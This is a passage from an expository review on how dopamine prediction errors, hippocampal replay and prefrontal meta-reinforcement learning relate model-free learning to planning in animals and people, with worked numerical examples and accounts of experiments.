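Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. Many of these neurons are in the midbrain, particularly the ventral tegmental area, and send fibres to the striatum and, more sparsely, to the cortex. Their activity resembles the prediction error in model-free learning so closely that many neuroscientists came to treat the two as the same. Later experiments suggest that dopamine also helps animals learn which events follow which. If so, reinforcement and planning share a teaching signal, so they might be less separate than the lesion experiments suggest.

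### Bursts, dips and the prediction error

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared the recordings with temporal difference learning, the family of rules that includes the model-free learner. The neurons fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue instead of the juice. If the cue came but the juice didn't, their firing dipped when the juice was due.

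The prediction error follows the same pattern. For an animal that only watches events, without acting, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. The first time the juice arrives, nothing has any stored value, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the cue has a value of 1, and because nothing before it predicts when it will arrive, the error at the cue is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice follows, the error is now 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

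Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, call this match "exceptional". Later work in monkeys found that the amount of firing also fits the equation, according to *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework*. On the standard account, summarised in *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice*, dopamine updates the values of states and actions by changing the strength of connections from cortex to striatum.

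The signal looked model-free because it is a single number, which measures how much better or worse things went than expected but not what happened. A world model needs a different kind of error, called a state prediction error. If an animal's model gives a 30 per cent chance that a tone will follow a light, and the tone comes, the error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, even if the tone has no value to the animal. A dopamine burst that depended only on reward could not teach the animal how often the tone follows the light.

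Even a reward prediction error can draw on a world model, because the equation does not specify where V comes from. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a review, describes an experiment in which rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, and then that the second cue brought reward. Their dopamine neurons fired at both cues, although the first had never been paired with reward. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, similarly argue that the predictions behind the signal are richer than the single chain of moments in standard models. These findings concern what goes into the signal, and experimenters have to manipulate dopamine to find out what it teaches.

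### Linking two neutral cues

Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, built on an experiment that their laboratory had published in 2017. The researchers had given rats a light-sensitive protein in their dopamine neurons, so that a laser could make the neurons fire. The 2017 experiment went as follows:

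1. On the first day, the rats saw a lamp (A) for ten seconds and then heard a sound (X), 16 times. There was no food.
2. On the second day, a new sound, C or D, sometimes accompanied the lamp, and X followed as usual. Because A already predicted X, blocking would normally keep the rats from learning much about C or D. On the trials with C, the researchers made the dopamine neurons fire for two seconds as X began. On the trials with D, they did so two or three minutes after X had ended.
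3. Over the next four days, X came before sugar pellets.
4. In the test, C and D came alone, without food, and the researchers counted how often the rats checked the food cup.

The rats checked the cup more often during C than during D. Control rats, which lacked the protein, treated the two sounds alike. The burst apparently restored the learning that A would otherwise have blocked.

The prediction is different if the dopamine signal is purely model-free. X had no value on the second day, so it had none to pass back to C. An artificial burst would act as a positive error and raise the value of C directly. That value would not be linked to sugar pellets, so spoiling the pellets later should not change how the rats responded to C.

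The researchers therefore devalued the pellets for ten of the stimulated rats. Five ate pellets just before an injection that made them ill, and the other five ate them about six hours after it. When C next came on, the first five checked the food cup less than the others. They must have expected pellets specifically, which they could do only through C's association with X. The groups were small, but the result matches what happens after ordinary learning about neutral cues.

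The rats might instead have linked C with food directly in the third stage, if X reminded them of C when it came before food. But X could remind them of C only if they had already linked the two sounds, so the burst would still have strengthened that link.

The artificial bursts lasted longer than natural ones, and dopamine neurons respond less to neutral events than to food. A second experiment in 2017 therefore tested whether dopamine is normally necessary. Rats learned that A came before X and B before Y, again without food. In 17 rats, the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons from half a second before B ended until two seconds into Y. X and Y were then each followed by pellets. In the test, the 17 rats spent less time at the food cup during B than during A, while 24 control rats spent about the same time there during each.

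### Does the cue itself become valuable?

A dopamine burst could strengthen the link between two cues and give the first one value. Sharpe and colleagues separated these effects in 2020 by testing whether rats would work for a cue. Animals will often press a lever just to hear a sound that has come before food, and they usually keep pressing after the food loses its value, so this test measures stored value. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum found in *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017) that rats will not normally work for a cue they have linked only with another neutral cue.

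The researchers repeated the blocking experiment and then gave the rats two levers. The rats pressed no more for C, the sound that the burst had affected, than for D, although C still led them to check the food cup. They did press for X, which had come directly before food, so the test could detect value. They would also press a lever to stimulate the same dopamine neurons.

Only eight rats had received the stimulation, on a few trials each, so C might have gained too little value to measure. Sharpe and colleagues ran another experiment in which the two explanations predict opposite results. When one neutral cue follows another very often, rats start to treat the second cue after the first as different from the second cue alone. Training the second cue with food then has less effect on the first. Adding bursts made rats check the food cup less during the first cue, as expected if bursts speed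 up this kind of learning. If bursts added value, the rats should have checked it more.

In a third experiment, which had 280 trials with stimulation, rats had to learn that one sound meant food only when a lamp came before it, and another sound meant food only when no lamp came before it. Stimulation helped them learn this rule but did not make them work harder for the lamp.

Dopamine could still teach values. Sharpe and colleagues point out that repeatedly stimulating dopamine neurons directly after a cue, with no other event to learn about, can make rats work for that cue. The same neurons may therefore support different kinds of learning in different conditions.

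Other experiments suggest that dopamine does more than assign value. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021), rats experienced two neutral cues together before one of them was paired with a mild shock. A drug that blocked either D1 or D2 receptors weakened the learning when given before the neutral pairings. Such drugs act throughout the brain, so this is weaker evidence about brief dopamine bursts than the laser experiments are. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new but neutral stimuli trigger dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and that this response fades as the stimuli become familiar. Raising or lowering the response changed how well mice later learned about the stimulus.

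In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning in an outcome-specific manner*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented the reward before the cue. A cue that comes after a reward cannot predict that reward, but animals still learn how the two are related. Silencing dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue prevented this learning.

These findings would fit the older recordings if dopamine signals errors in predicting events in general, with reward errors being an especially strong case. The rest of the brain would then need a way to distinguish whether a burst concerns a sound, a taste or a value. Different groups of dopamine neurons might carry different errors, or the region that receives the dopamine might determine what that region learns.

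Dopamine's part in linking C with X does not show that reinforcement trained the world model. No reward followed either sound when the rats formed the link, and the link reflected what had happened, whether or not it was good for the rats. But natural dopamine bursts are strongest at unexpected rewards, so if bursts strengthen links, an animal may learn most about the events that lead up to a reward. Reward would then tune the model only weakly, by affecting how much of the world it covers without determining what follows what.

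### Working backwards from a reward

In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) reject the prediction-error account. They propose that when something important happens, such as a reward, the animal searches its memory for what came before. In their account, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning, and the animal uses what it finds to build a map of causes and effects.

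The two directions can give very different numbers. Suppose that a tone sounds 100 times and a reward follows on ten of those occasions, with no rewards at other times. Looking forwards, the tone leads to reward 10 per cent of the time. Looking backwards, the tone came before every reward. An animal that had stored only the backward figure could work out the forward one by Bayes' rule:

P(reward after tone) = P(tone before reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

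Here this gives 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

Jeong and colleagues planned 11 tests for which the two accounts predict different results, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the first, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. The dopamine response grew in every mouse, but if dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the response should be largest at first and then shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn to like the sugar. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, although a reward that comes sooner than expected should produce a larger error.

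In another test, a tone came three seconds before the sugar. The dopamine response to the tone appeared well before the mice began to lick in anticipation. After the mice had learned, the researchers lengthened the delay to nine seconds. The mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the tone hardly changed, although a later reward should be worth less.

If this account is right, dopamine mainly trains a kind of world model, and the values that guide behaviour come from that model. The classic recordings would then be poor evidence for a separate model-free learner.

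Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) reply in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* with an experiment on extra rewards. If a tone has come before all 40 of a mouse's rewards and the mouse then gets 40 more without the tone, the backward figure falls from 100 to 50 per cent. It falls by the same amount whether the extra rewards come unannounced or after a different cue, so the backward account predicts a similar loss of interest in the tone in both cases. But licking and dopamine responses to the tone fell only when the extra rewards came unannounced.

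Temporal difference learning can explain the difference if the learner represents the time between trials in a suitable way. When rewards may come at any moment, waiting itself becomes valuable, so the tone improves on it less. When another cue announces the extra rewards, the mouse has less reason to expect one while it waits. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the study, concludes that dopamine does signal prediction errors, and that these depend on what the animal believes is happening. This defence gives up part of the original account, because a learner whose values depend on beliefs about an unseen situation needs some knowledge of how the task works, which is part of what a world model contains.

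Jeong and colleagues' laboratory responded in January 2026 with a preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026). Mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, was followed by sugar half the time. In one group, A was then played repeatedly without sugar until the mice stopped licking. In a second group, A was also played without sugar, but B was still followed by it. Next, neither tone brought sugar for a period, and then both tones did again. The first group started licking at A again within a few trials, so it had kept the old memory. The second group relearned A as slowly as it had first learned it, and 40 per cent of its mice never relearned it.

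On the backward account, the rewards after B had erased the memory of A because A had not preceded any of them. Silencing dopamine neurons when those rewards arrived preserved the memory. The rewards still erased the memory when they came in separate sessions, more than two days after the mice had stopped licking at A. This result counts against theories in which the animal decides during extinction whether to keep the old memory or store a new one.

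To explain the results of Qian and colleagues, Jeong and colleagues suggest that mice partly confuse cues that bring the same reward, so a second cue protects the memory of the first. There is independent evidence that animals confuse such cues, but the original theory did not include this. One version of the prediction-error account also predicted the difference between the first two groups, though not the effect of silencing dopamine. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues trained rats with two cues, each paired with a different food, and then gave them one of the foods without either cue. The rats approached less at the cue for that food. Their learning was specific to a food, so they could not have learned only a value.

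The two sides of the dispute have moved closer on planning, and both now connect dopamine with knowledge of how events are related. They still disagree about whether this knowledge mainly supplies the predictions that the dopamine signal is based on or is learned from that signal.

### Reward without dopamine, and dopamine without reward

Reward can also change behaviour by providing information. In 2024 Marta Blanco-Pozo, Thomas Akam and Mark Walton published a study of mice performing a version of the two-step task. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's next choices, and dopamine activity followed prediction errors that reflected the structure of the task. But stimulating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome of a trial did not change the mice's later choices.

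They explained this with a model of two networks. One represents the cortex and learns to predict what the animal will observe, and so to track which option is currently good. The other represents the basal ganglia and uses reward prediction errors to learn what to do in each case. Once both have learned, the animal can infer from a reward on the left that the left is now good, and act on this without changing any stored value. The reward then serves as evidence, much as seeing the wall does for the rat in the maze. Akam had earlier raised the same possibility as an objection to interpreting such choices as planning.

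Dopamine can also drive learning without reward. Francesca Greenstreet and her colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine in the tail (the rearmost part) of the striatum signals how unexpected a movement is. Mice in their experiment learned which way to move after each of several sounds. The signal strengthened the connection between a sound and the movement that usually followed it, regardless of the movement's value. In the rule for habits formed by repetition, where H is the strength of a habit, the term 1 − H is this kind of error, large when the action is unusual in that situation and close to zero when the animal nearly always takes it.

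There is indirect evidence of a similar connection in people. In *Maturation of striatal dopamine supports the development of habitual behavior through adolescence*, Petrie, Parr and colleagues (2025) used iron in brain tissue as a rough marker of dopamine in 217 people aged 10 to 32. People who tended to repeat their first choice in the two-step task regardless of what had happened had more iron in the putamen than others of their age, and those who planned more had less. These are correlations, and tissue iron is a very indirect measure of bursts of dopamine firing.

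### A cortex that learns structure and a subcortex that learns values

If the dopamine reaching the striatum is mostly about reward, while the cortex learns mostly from other errors, the two regions could divide the work. Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning when cortical memory is limited*, simulated an animal that combines a model-free learner with a planner that can remember only a few facts about the world. The animal moves along branching paths by choosing a series of actions, each of which leads to one place or another by chance. Where the planner has no facts about an action, it uses the value stored by the model-free learner.

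The planner has to choose which facts to keep. One strategy is to keep those that have led to reward. Another is to keep facts about the first choices on the path, whether or not they have led to reward, because these help the planner reach many different goals. In one typical simulation, the planner had room for four facts and the reward moved after 200 runs. The strategy based on reward did better except in about the first 25 runs after the move, when the strategy based on structure did better. So when rewards move often, it can be better for the cortex to learn the general layout and leave the details of current reward to the subcortex.

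Farrell and Toyoizumi suggest that this could explain why the cortex receives less dopamine than the striatum, and that dopamine neurons tuned to reward may mainly serve the striatum while those tuned to sensory surprises serve the cortex. But they wrote both strategies into the program rather than having reward or evolution select them. They also reset the stored values to zero when the reward moved, which gave the simulated animal a clean start that a real animal would not get. They propose comparing people's choices with each strategy just after a reward moves, when the two strategies lead to different first choices.

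The strategies give different results on the training test. When reward determines which facts the planner keeps, reinforcement trains the planner, but only in this way. When the planner keeps facts about structure, it builds its world model largely without reward and needs reward only to score the results. In both cases, the model-free learner gets its values from actual rewards, so the planner does not train it.

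In another model from 2026, by Greenstreet, Jesse Geerts and colleagues, the subcortex depends on the cortex. As Farrell and Toyoizumi describe it, the cortex learns a compressed description of what each action leads to, and the model-free learner uses these descriptions to learn the actions' values. Actions with similar results get similar descriptions, so what the animal learns about one can carry over to the others. The world model therefore shapes what reinforcement can learn, the reverse of the nesting that the tower suggests. The model may make the subcortex too dependent on the cortex, because animals can perform some well-practised skills without the motor cortex, although they need it to learn them.

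### What a shared signal implies

A shared teaching signal does not make reinforcement and planning one kind of process. In the experiments on neutral cues, rats learned that C led to X without coming to value C, so the same dopamine neurons supported one kind of learning without the other. The shared signal also does not make one process the trainer of the other, since dopamine could support each separately. Dopamine may also help train a network in the prefrontal cortex that learns by itself, which would be closer to real nesting.

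Dopamine's role in learning both values and world models makes the two harder to separate by experiment. Blocking dopamine from birth would be a poor test of whether planning needs reinforcement to develop, since the animal might fail to plan only because it had never learned which events follow which. A better experiment would leave dopamine intact and deliver food regardless of what the young animal did. The animal could then learn about its surroundings, with little chance for reward to favour one action over another, before facing its first problem that required a plan.

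## Hippocampal replay as offline learning and as planning

Dopamine neurons respond to events as they happen, but an animal may also learn from events it only remembers or imagines. Most of the evidence for this comes from the hippocampus. It contains place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. As a rat runs down a corridor, its place cells fire one after another, so an experimenter who records enough of them can tell where the rat is from the firing alone.

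When the rat stops to eat, rest or sleep, the same cells often fire in sequence again. Neuroscientists call this replay. A replay lasts tens to hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, while the run takes seconds. Most replays come during sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus. The sequence can run forwards or backwards, and it can show a distant place or a shortcut the rat has never taken.

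*The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) lists functions that researchers have proposed for replay, including storing memories, planning routes and reinforcement learning. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) adds that some replay may have no function and just reflect how the cells are already connected. Replay is part of planning if it helps a rat forecast where its next choice will lead. If it instead changes the stored values of actions, the rat is using its knowledge of the world to train its reinforcement system, which reverses the order of the levels in the tower.

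### Learning from imagined experience

In 1990, the computer scientist Richard Sutton described a learner of the second kind, called Dyna. As Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) explain in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Dyna chooses actions only by their stored values, like any model-free learner. But between actions, it picks a state and action from memory and uses its world model to generate the next state and the reward. It then computes a prediction error and corrects the stored value, as it would after a real event.

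Suppose a rat passes through three places in a row, and the third leads to a reward of 1. The values start at zero, and the discount is 0.9. Because the learning rate is 1, each update replaces a place's value with the reward that follows it plus 0.9 times the value of the next place.

| | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one run | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After two runs | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
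| After three runs | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After one run and one backward replay | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Without replay, the first place gains value only on the third run. One backward replay after the first run gives the places, from last to first, the values 1, 0.9 and 0.81. A planner looking ahead from each place would calculate the same values. In Dyna, planning therefore applies to imagined events the same update that reinforcement learning applies to real ones.

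The order of the replay matters. In a single forward replay, the rat would update the first place before the second had gained any value, so the first place's value would stay at zero.

In this example, a plain memory of the run would be enough. A world model can do more because it can combine facts the rat learned at different times. In the maze with the walled-off pellet, a Dyna learner could simulate the five unrewarded runs and then turn right on its first real run.

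This makes some earlier evidence for planning less clear. Devaluation experiments leave time between the illness and the test, when a rat could retrain its stored values. A rat that then presses the lever less must know which food the lever produces, but it may not use that knowledge when it chooses.

*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that if Dyna does no planning at the moment of choice, it does no better than ordinary model-free learning when it has had too little time for replay or when the situation is completely new. A planner doesn't have this weakness, so an animal that made a good choice straight after learning something new would be planning in the ordinary sense.

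### Which memories to replay

A rat has far more memories than it has time to replay. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2018 that the brain should first replay whichever memory will lead to the most additional reward. *Exploring replay* describes their theory as combining Dyna with prioritised sweeping, an older computing method that works backwards from surprising events. Each replay updates one stored value, and the update is useful only if it changes what the animal does.

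In the theory, the priority of a replay is its gain multiplied by its need. Gain is the extra reward the animal would get on each visit to a place because the replay had improved its choice there. Need is the number of times the animal expects to visit that place, with earlier visits counting more.

For example, suppose a rat values the left turn at a junction at 0.5 and the right turn at 0.3, and always takes the one it values more. A replay that raised the value of the right turn to 0.9 would make the rat switch and get 0.9 instead of 0.5, a gain of 0.4. A replay that lowered the value of the left turn to 0.1 would also make it switch, and it would get 0.3 instead of 0.1, a gain of 0.2. Raising the value of the left turn to 0.9 would bring no gain, because the rat would have gone left anyway. If the rat expects to visit this junction five times, the replay with a gain of 0.4 has a priority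 of 0.4 × 5 = 2. It should come before a replay with a gain of 1 at a junction the rat expects to visit once, which has a priority of 1.

The theory explains why replay runs backwards after a reward. When the rat finds unexpected food, only the last step before the food has any gain, because the earlier steps lead to places whose values have not changed. Once the rat has replayed the last step, the step before it has a gain too, and so on back to the start. Before a run, the values have often settled, so differences in need matter more. Need is highest where the rat is and in the places it will soon reach, so replay tends to run forwards.

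Rats on a straight track show this pattern. Kamran Diba and György Buzsáki found in 2007 that 841 of 887 forward replays came before a run, while 395 of 464 backward replays came at the end of one. Other researchers found that backward replay becomes more frequent when the reward grows and less frequent when it shrinks, while forward replay hardly changes. Mattar and Daw's simulation also reproduced this. On a track with nowhere better to go, learning that the reward has shrunk doesn't help the rat choose, so the replay has little or no gain. By contrast, a rat can avoid an electric shock by staying away. Rats that had received shocks at one end of a track replayed the path to that end and then did not go there.

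These matches are in the general pattern of replay, and the theory does not easily explain how a brain could produce it. An animal could not calculate the gain of a replay without already knowing what the replay would teach it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes a model that avoids this problem by selecting memories according to the animal's experience and the layout of its surroundings. Early in learning, the model's sequences are often optimal under Mattar and Daw's theory, and it learns almost as well as an agent that follows that theory. The patterns in rats may therefore come from a simple rule that produces useful replay without calculating its gain.

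### Revaluation during rest in people

Gershman, Markman and Otto designed an experiment in which a Dyna learner would make a mistake that both a simple model-free learner and a well-informed planner would avoid. It had four phases:

1. Students learned that choosing picture A on a black screen led to a green screen, and that choosing B led to a blue one. There was no money yet.
2. They chose between A and B for money, without going on to the next screen. A paid 2 cents and B paid 1 cent.
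3. They started on the green or the blue screen and chose between two more pictures. Green paid 1 or 2 cents, and blue paid 10 or 25.
4. They chose between A and B again, without seeing what they earned. Only this first choice counted.

A model-free learner would still prefer A in the last phase, because it had never received the money on the blue screen after choosing B. A planner would also prefer A if it understood that the second screen no longer mattered. But during the third phase, a Dyna learner would have imagined choosing B and reaching the blue screen, which would have raised B's stored value. It would still use that value in the last phase, when the blue screen no longer counted.

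Many students behaved like the Dyna learner. In the first experiment, with 119 students, those with no other task chose B 12 per cent of the time in the second phase and 56 per cent in the last. Others counted high-pitched tones during the third phase, and they chose B only 41 per cent of the time in the last phase. This fits the idea that the students imagined less experience while counting. In a second experiment, counting made no clear difference when the third phase had 50 trials instead of 30.

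In a third experiment, all the students counted tones, and half then rested for three minutes while listening to a piano piece by Prokofiev. Those who rested chose B 54 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for those who continued without a break. The break gave the students who rested no new information, so they must have made further use of what they already knew.

The students might have planned two steps ahead by mistake in the last phase. Gershman and colleagues tested this by moving the counting task to that phase, where it should have interfered with planning. Moving it made no significant difference, even when new instructions stated that the second choice would not affect payment.

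This makes planning at the moment of choice less likely, but the plan may have been too easy for counting to disrupt. The students only had to remember that B led to blue and that blue was highly rewarded. They may also have planned in advance, using the rest to decide to choose B next time. The experiment cannot distinguish a stored decision of this kind from a stored value raised by imagined experience. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate theories of competing systems could also explain their results.

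In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) looked for signs of replay in the brains of 24 people. In a scanner, the participants played a thief who searched buildings for money. They first learned which rooms led to the best rewards, then revisited only the later rooms, where the rewards had sometimes changed. Finally they chose again at the entrance, without feedback. To choose well, they had to combine the new rewards with what they already knew about the route. During rest periods, the researchers looked for a pattern of brain activity associated with one of the places in the game.

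The more strongly this pattern reappeared during rest, the more likely people were to change their later choice in the right direction. Brain responses to surprising rewards predicted both the replay and the change. The link between replay and choice is a correlation, so people who thought harder about the game may have shown more replay and more change. The measure shows that a place came back to mind, but not what the brain did with it.

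Momennejad and colleagues expected any large prediction error to trigger replay, whether the outcome was better or worse than expected, as in prioritised sweeping. Under Mattar and Daw's theory, a surprise should trigger replay only if the replay could improve a choice. An experimenter could test between these accounts by comparing equally large surprises, only some of which give people a reason to choose differently.

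### What rats replay before they choose

Recordings from rats show the content of replay in more detail, but they conflict on whether it predicts what the rat does next. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded from up to 250 neurons at a time in each of four rats. The rats searched an open arena, two metres square, with 36 small wells. They first had to find liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well, and could then get more from a "home" well, which stayed in the same place all day and moved the next. For the first 19 trials of each day, the rat set out for the home well from a different well each time.

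When the rats were stopped away from the home well, their replays often ran from where they were to that well. These replays matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the path it had just taken. This was true even in the first 19 trials, when the rat had not yet run from its current well to that home well, so those replays could not have been repeats of a stored run.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, found something quite different in an eight-arm maze. Only one arm gave a large reward at any time. After 4 to 15 rewards, the reward moved to another arm without warning, so the rat had to search for it again. Before each choice, the rat had to visit two feeding ports and wait at the second for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time for replay.

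The four rats did not consistently replay the arm they were about to choose. Before a choice, they most often replayed the arm that had held the reward before it last moved. While they were searching, this arm accounted for about 20 per cent of their replays of the arms, compared with 12.5 per cent expected by chance. They replayed the arm they had just visited less often than expected by chance, and replayed arms they had not visited for a while more often than recently visited ones. After finding the new reward, the rats replayed the correct arm no less before mistakes than before correct choices. A statistical model using the preceding replays distinguished mistakes from correct choices little or no better than guessing.

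Gillespie and colleagues suggest that Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed the way home because they had so often found chocolate there. In the eight-arm maze, replay of the current reward arm became reliably more common only after the rat had collected at least five rewards there. This explains why home appeared so often, but not why Pfeiffer and Foster's replays still matched the path the rats then took, and showed home less, when the rats were about to go somewhere else.

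The two tasks also required different amounts of planning. A rat in the open arena had to work out a new route from a new starting point. In the eight-arm maze, every arm was a single familiar corridor, so the rat only had to remember which one to enter. If the brain plans only when planning is useful, it might replay future paths in the arena and something else in the maze.

Evidence from people supports this explanation. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, and did so more when planning was more useful. After they learned the result, when they had no choice to make, they replayed paths they had not taken recently. Replay may therefore serve both functions at different times. However, Gillespie and colleagues' rats replayed neglected arms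 just before a choice as well.

*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* also gives evidence about the timing of replay, from four rats in a maze with a safe arm and an arm where they received shocks. Almost all the replays happened between trials, at the main feeding place. Twice, one rat replayed a path up the shock arm just before entering the safe arm. The rat may have used these replays to foresee the shocks and avoid them, but two events are too few to tell.

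Newer work has not settled the disagreement. *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps* reports that, in the three seconds before animals left a starting point, hippocampal sequences differed according to the animals' next destination. This supports the planning account. However, the review *The hippocampus as a generative model* takes Gillespie and colleagues' result as a sign that replay may not plan the next move. It suggests that replay protects old memories and trains the world model for later use.

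### Does the planner train the reinforcement system?

Of the results here, those of Gershman and colleagues best fit a planner that trains stored values, because people acted on knowledge of the second screen when it no longer applied, and rest strengthened this effect. Backward replay after a reward also fits, because it happens at the right time and in the order that carries value to earlier places most quickly.

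Replay could drive this training through the ventral striatum, an area that responds to reward prediction errors. Gershman and colleagues cite recordings from sleeping rats in which hippocampal replay coincided with activity there. Replayed events could therefore set off prediction errors and change stored values in the same way as real ones, but the timing alone does not show that any value changed.

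Pfeiffer and Foster's result fits either account. A forward replay could be a forecast that the rat uses straight away. But Pfeiffer and Foster also speculate that replay strengthens the link between each place on the route and its value, or the action to take there, and that the rat follows these links as it runs. In that case, the same replay would both plan the route and train the stored values that guide the rat along it.

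Gillespie and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with Dyna. The rats kept replaying an old reward arm through at least two more moves of the reward. If these replays included the old reward, they should have raised the arm's value and drawn the rats back, and if they included the reward's absence, they should have kept the rats away. Neither happened, because within a few trials of the move the rats were visiting the old arm about as often as arms that had never held a reward that day, even though they replayed it more. Replay that only failed to predict the next choice would not be a problem for Dyna, since imagined practice may affect choices only much later. But by Mattar and Daw's measure, a replay that changes no choices has no gain, so it should be rare.

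These replays make more sense if they preserve the rat's map of the maze. Reward would then influence which parts of the map the rat maintained, since the rats favoured places where they had repeatedly found reward. This is a weak form of nesting in the usual direction, with reward tuning the world model. The brain could also use other replays to train stored values. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, by Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, relates replay to planning in a network that itself learns from reward.

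Experiments that interrupt replay could show what it does. Pfeiffer and Foster cite studies in which electrical stimulation cut ripples short. Interrupting ripples during sleep impaired learning, and interrupting them in waking rats impaired memory for recent events but not for fixed rules. However, the stimulation stops every replay while it is on, whatever path the replay represents. A better test would interrupt only replays of one path. If replay updates stored values, as in Dyna, the values on that path should change more slowly, and so should the rat's choices there, even hours later. If replay only supports planning at the moment of choice, interrupting it during an earlier rest should make no difference.

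If animals learn as Dyna does, the planner trains the reinforcement system, and both the nested view and the co-equal view need revising. Evolution could still have produced both systems and connected them. The reinforcement system would depend only partly on the planner, because a Dyna learner without its world model can still learn from real rewards, though more slowly.

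## The prefrontal cortex as a learner trained by reward

The work on replay suggests that a planner may train the reinforcement system. A theory of the prefrontal cortex proposes the reverse, that learning from reward trains a second learner, which can then behave like a planner. This theory is the strongest case for nesting within a single brain.

*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2018) addresses an apparent overlap between the prefrontal cortex and the dopamine system. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex track recent actions and rewards, and their activity reflects how the animal turns these into values and the values into choices. That is nearly everything a reinforcement learner has to do, yet dopamine and the striatum appear to do it too. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) assigned model-free learning to dopamine and planning to the prefrontal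 cortex. But dopamine signals reflect the structure of a task, which they should not do under that division.

### One learning process that produces another

The theory of Wang and colleagues has three premises:

1. The prefrontal cortex, together with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus connected to it, works as a recurrent network. Its units feed back into each other, so its activity carries traces of earlier events. It receives what the animal sees, its last action and its last reward, and it produces the next action and an estimate of value.
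2. Dopamine carries a reward prediction error and slowly adjusts the strength of the connections by a model-free rule.
3. The animal faces a series of related tasks.

When all three conditions hold, the slow changes in the connections can produce a second, faster learner that works through the network's activity. Wang and colleagues call this meta-reinforcement learning.

The first demonstration used a choice between two actions, left and right. Each gave a reward with a certain probability, and the probabilities were new in every episode. After training a network on many such problems, the researchers fixed its connections and gave it more problems. The network still tried both actions and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this problem. Its connections could no longer change, so the learning had to be in its activity. A reward on the left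 changed the activity in a way that made left more likely next time, and training had shaped the connections so that these changes were useful.

The second learner also adapts to the kind of problem it was trained on. If the two probabilities always added up to 1 during training, the network found the better action faster, because every result on the left was then also evidence about the right. In another simulation, the trained network's own learning rate, estimated from its choices, was orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to adjust its connections. It also rose when the payoffs began to change often, as it does in people.

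### The two-step task with fixed connections

The simulation most relevant to planning used a version of the two-step task designed for rats. Choosing A led to one second-stage state 80 per cent of the time and to the other 20 per cent, and choosing B did the reverse. One state gave a reward on 90 per cent of visits and the other on 10 per cent. Before each trial there was a 2.5 per cent chance that the two reward probabilities would swap.

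Wang and colleagues trained a network of 48 units on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. They then fixed the connections and tested the network on 300 more episodes. They repeated the procedure eight times from different random starting points.

To choose well, the network has to work out which colour is currently good. Suppose it has no idea, chooses A, reaches blue by a rare transition and gets a reward. A reward is nine times as likely if blue is the good colour, so the probability that blue is good rises from 50 to 90 per cent, or to 88 per cent if we allow for a switch before the next trial. Blue should then pay 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.80 of the time, and red 0.20. The two choices are worth

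A = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.32

B = 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.68

A planner that makes this calculation switches to B, while a simple model-free learner repeats A. The trained networks chose like the planner, even though a purely model-free rule had set their connections.

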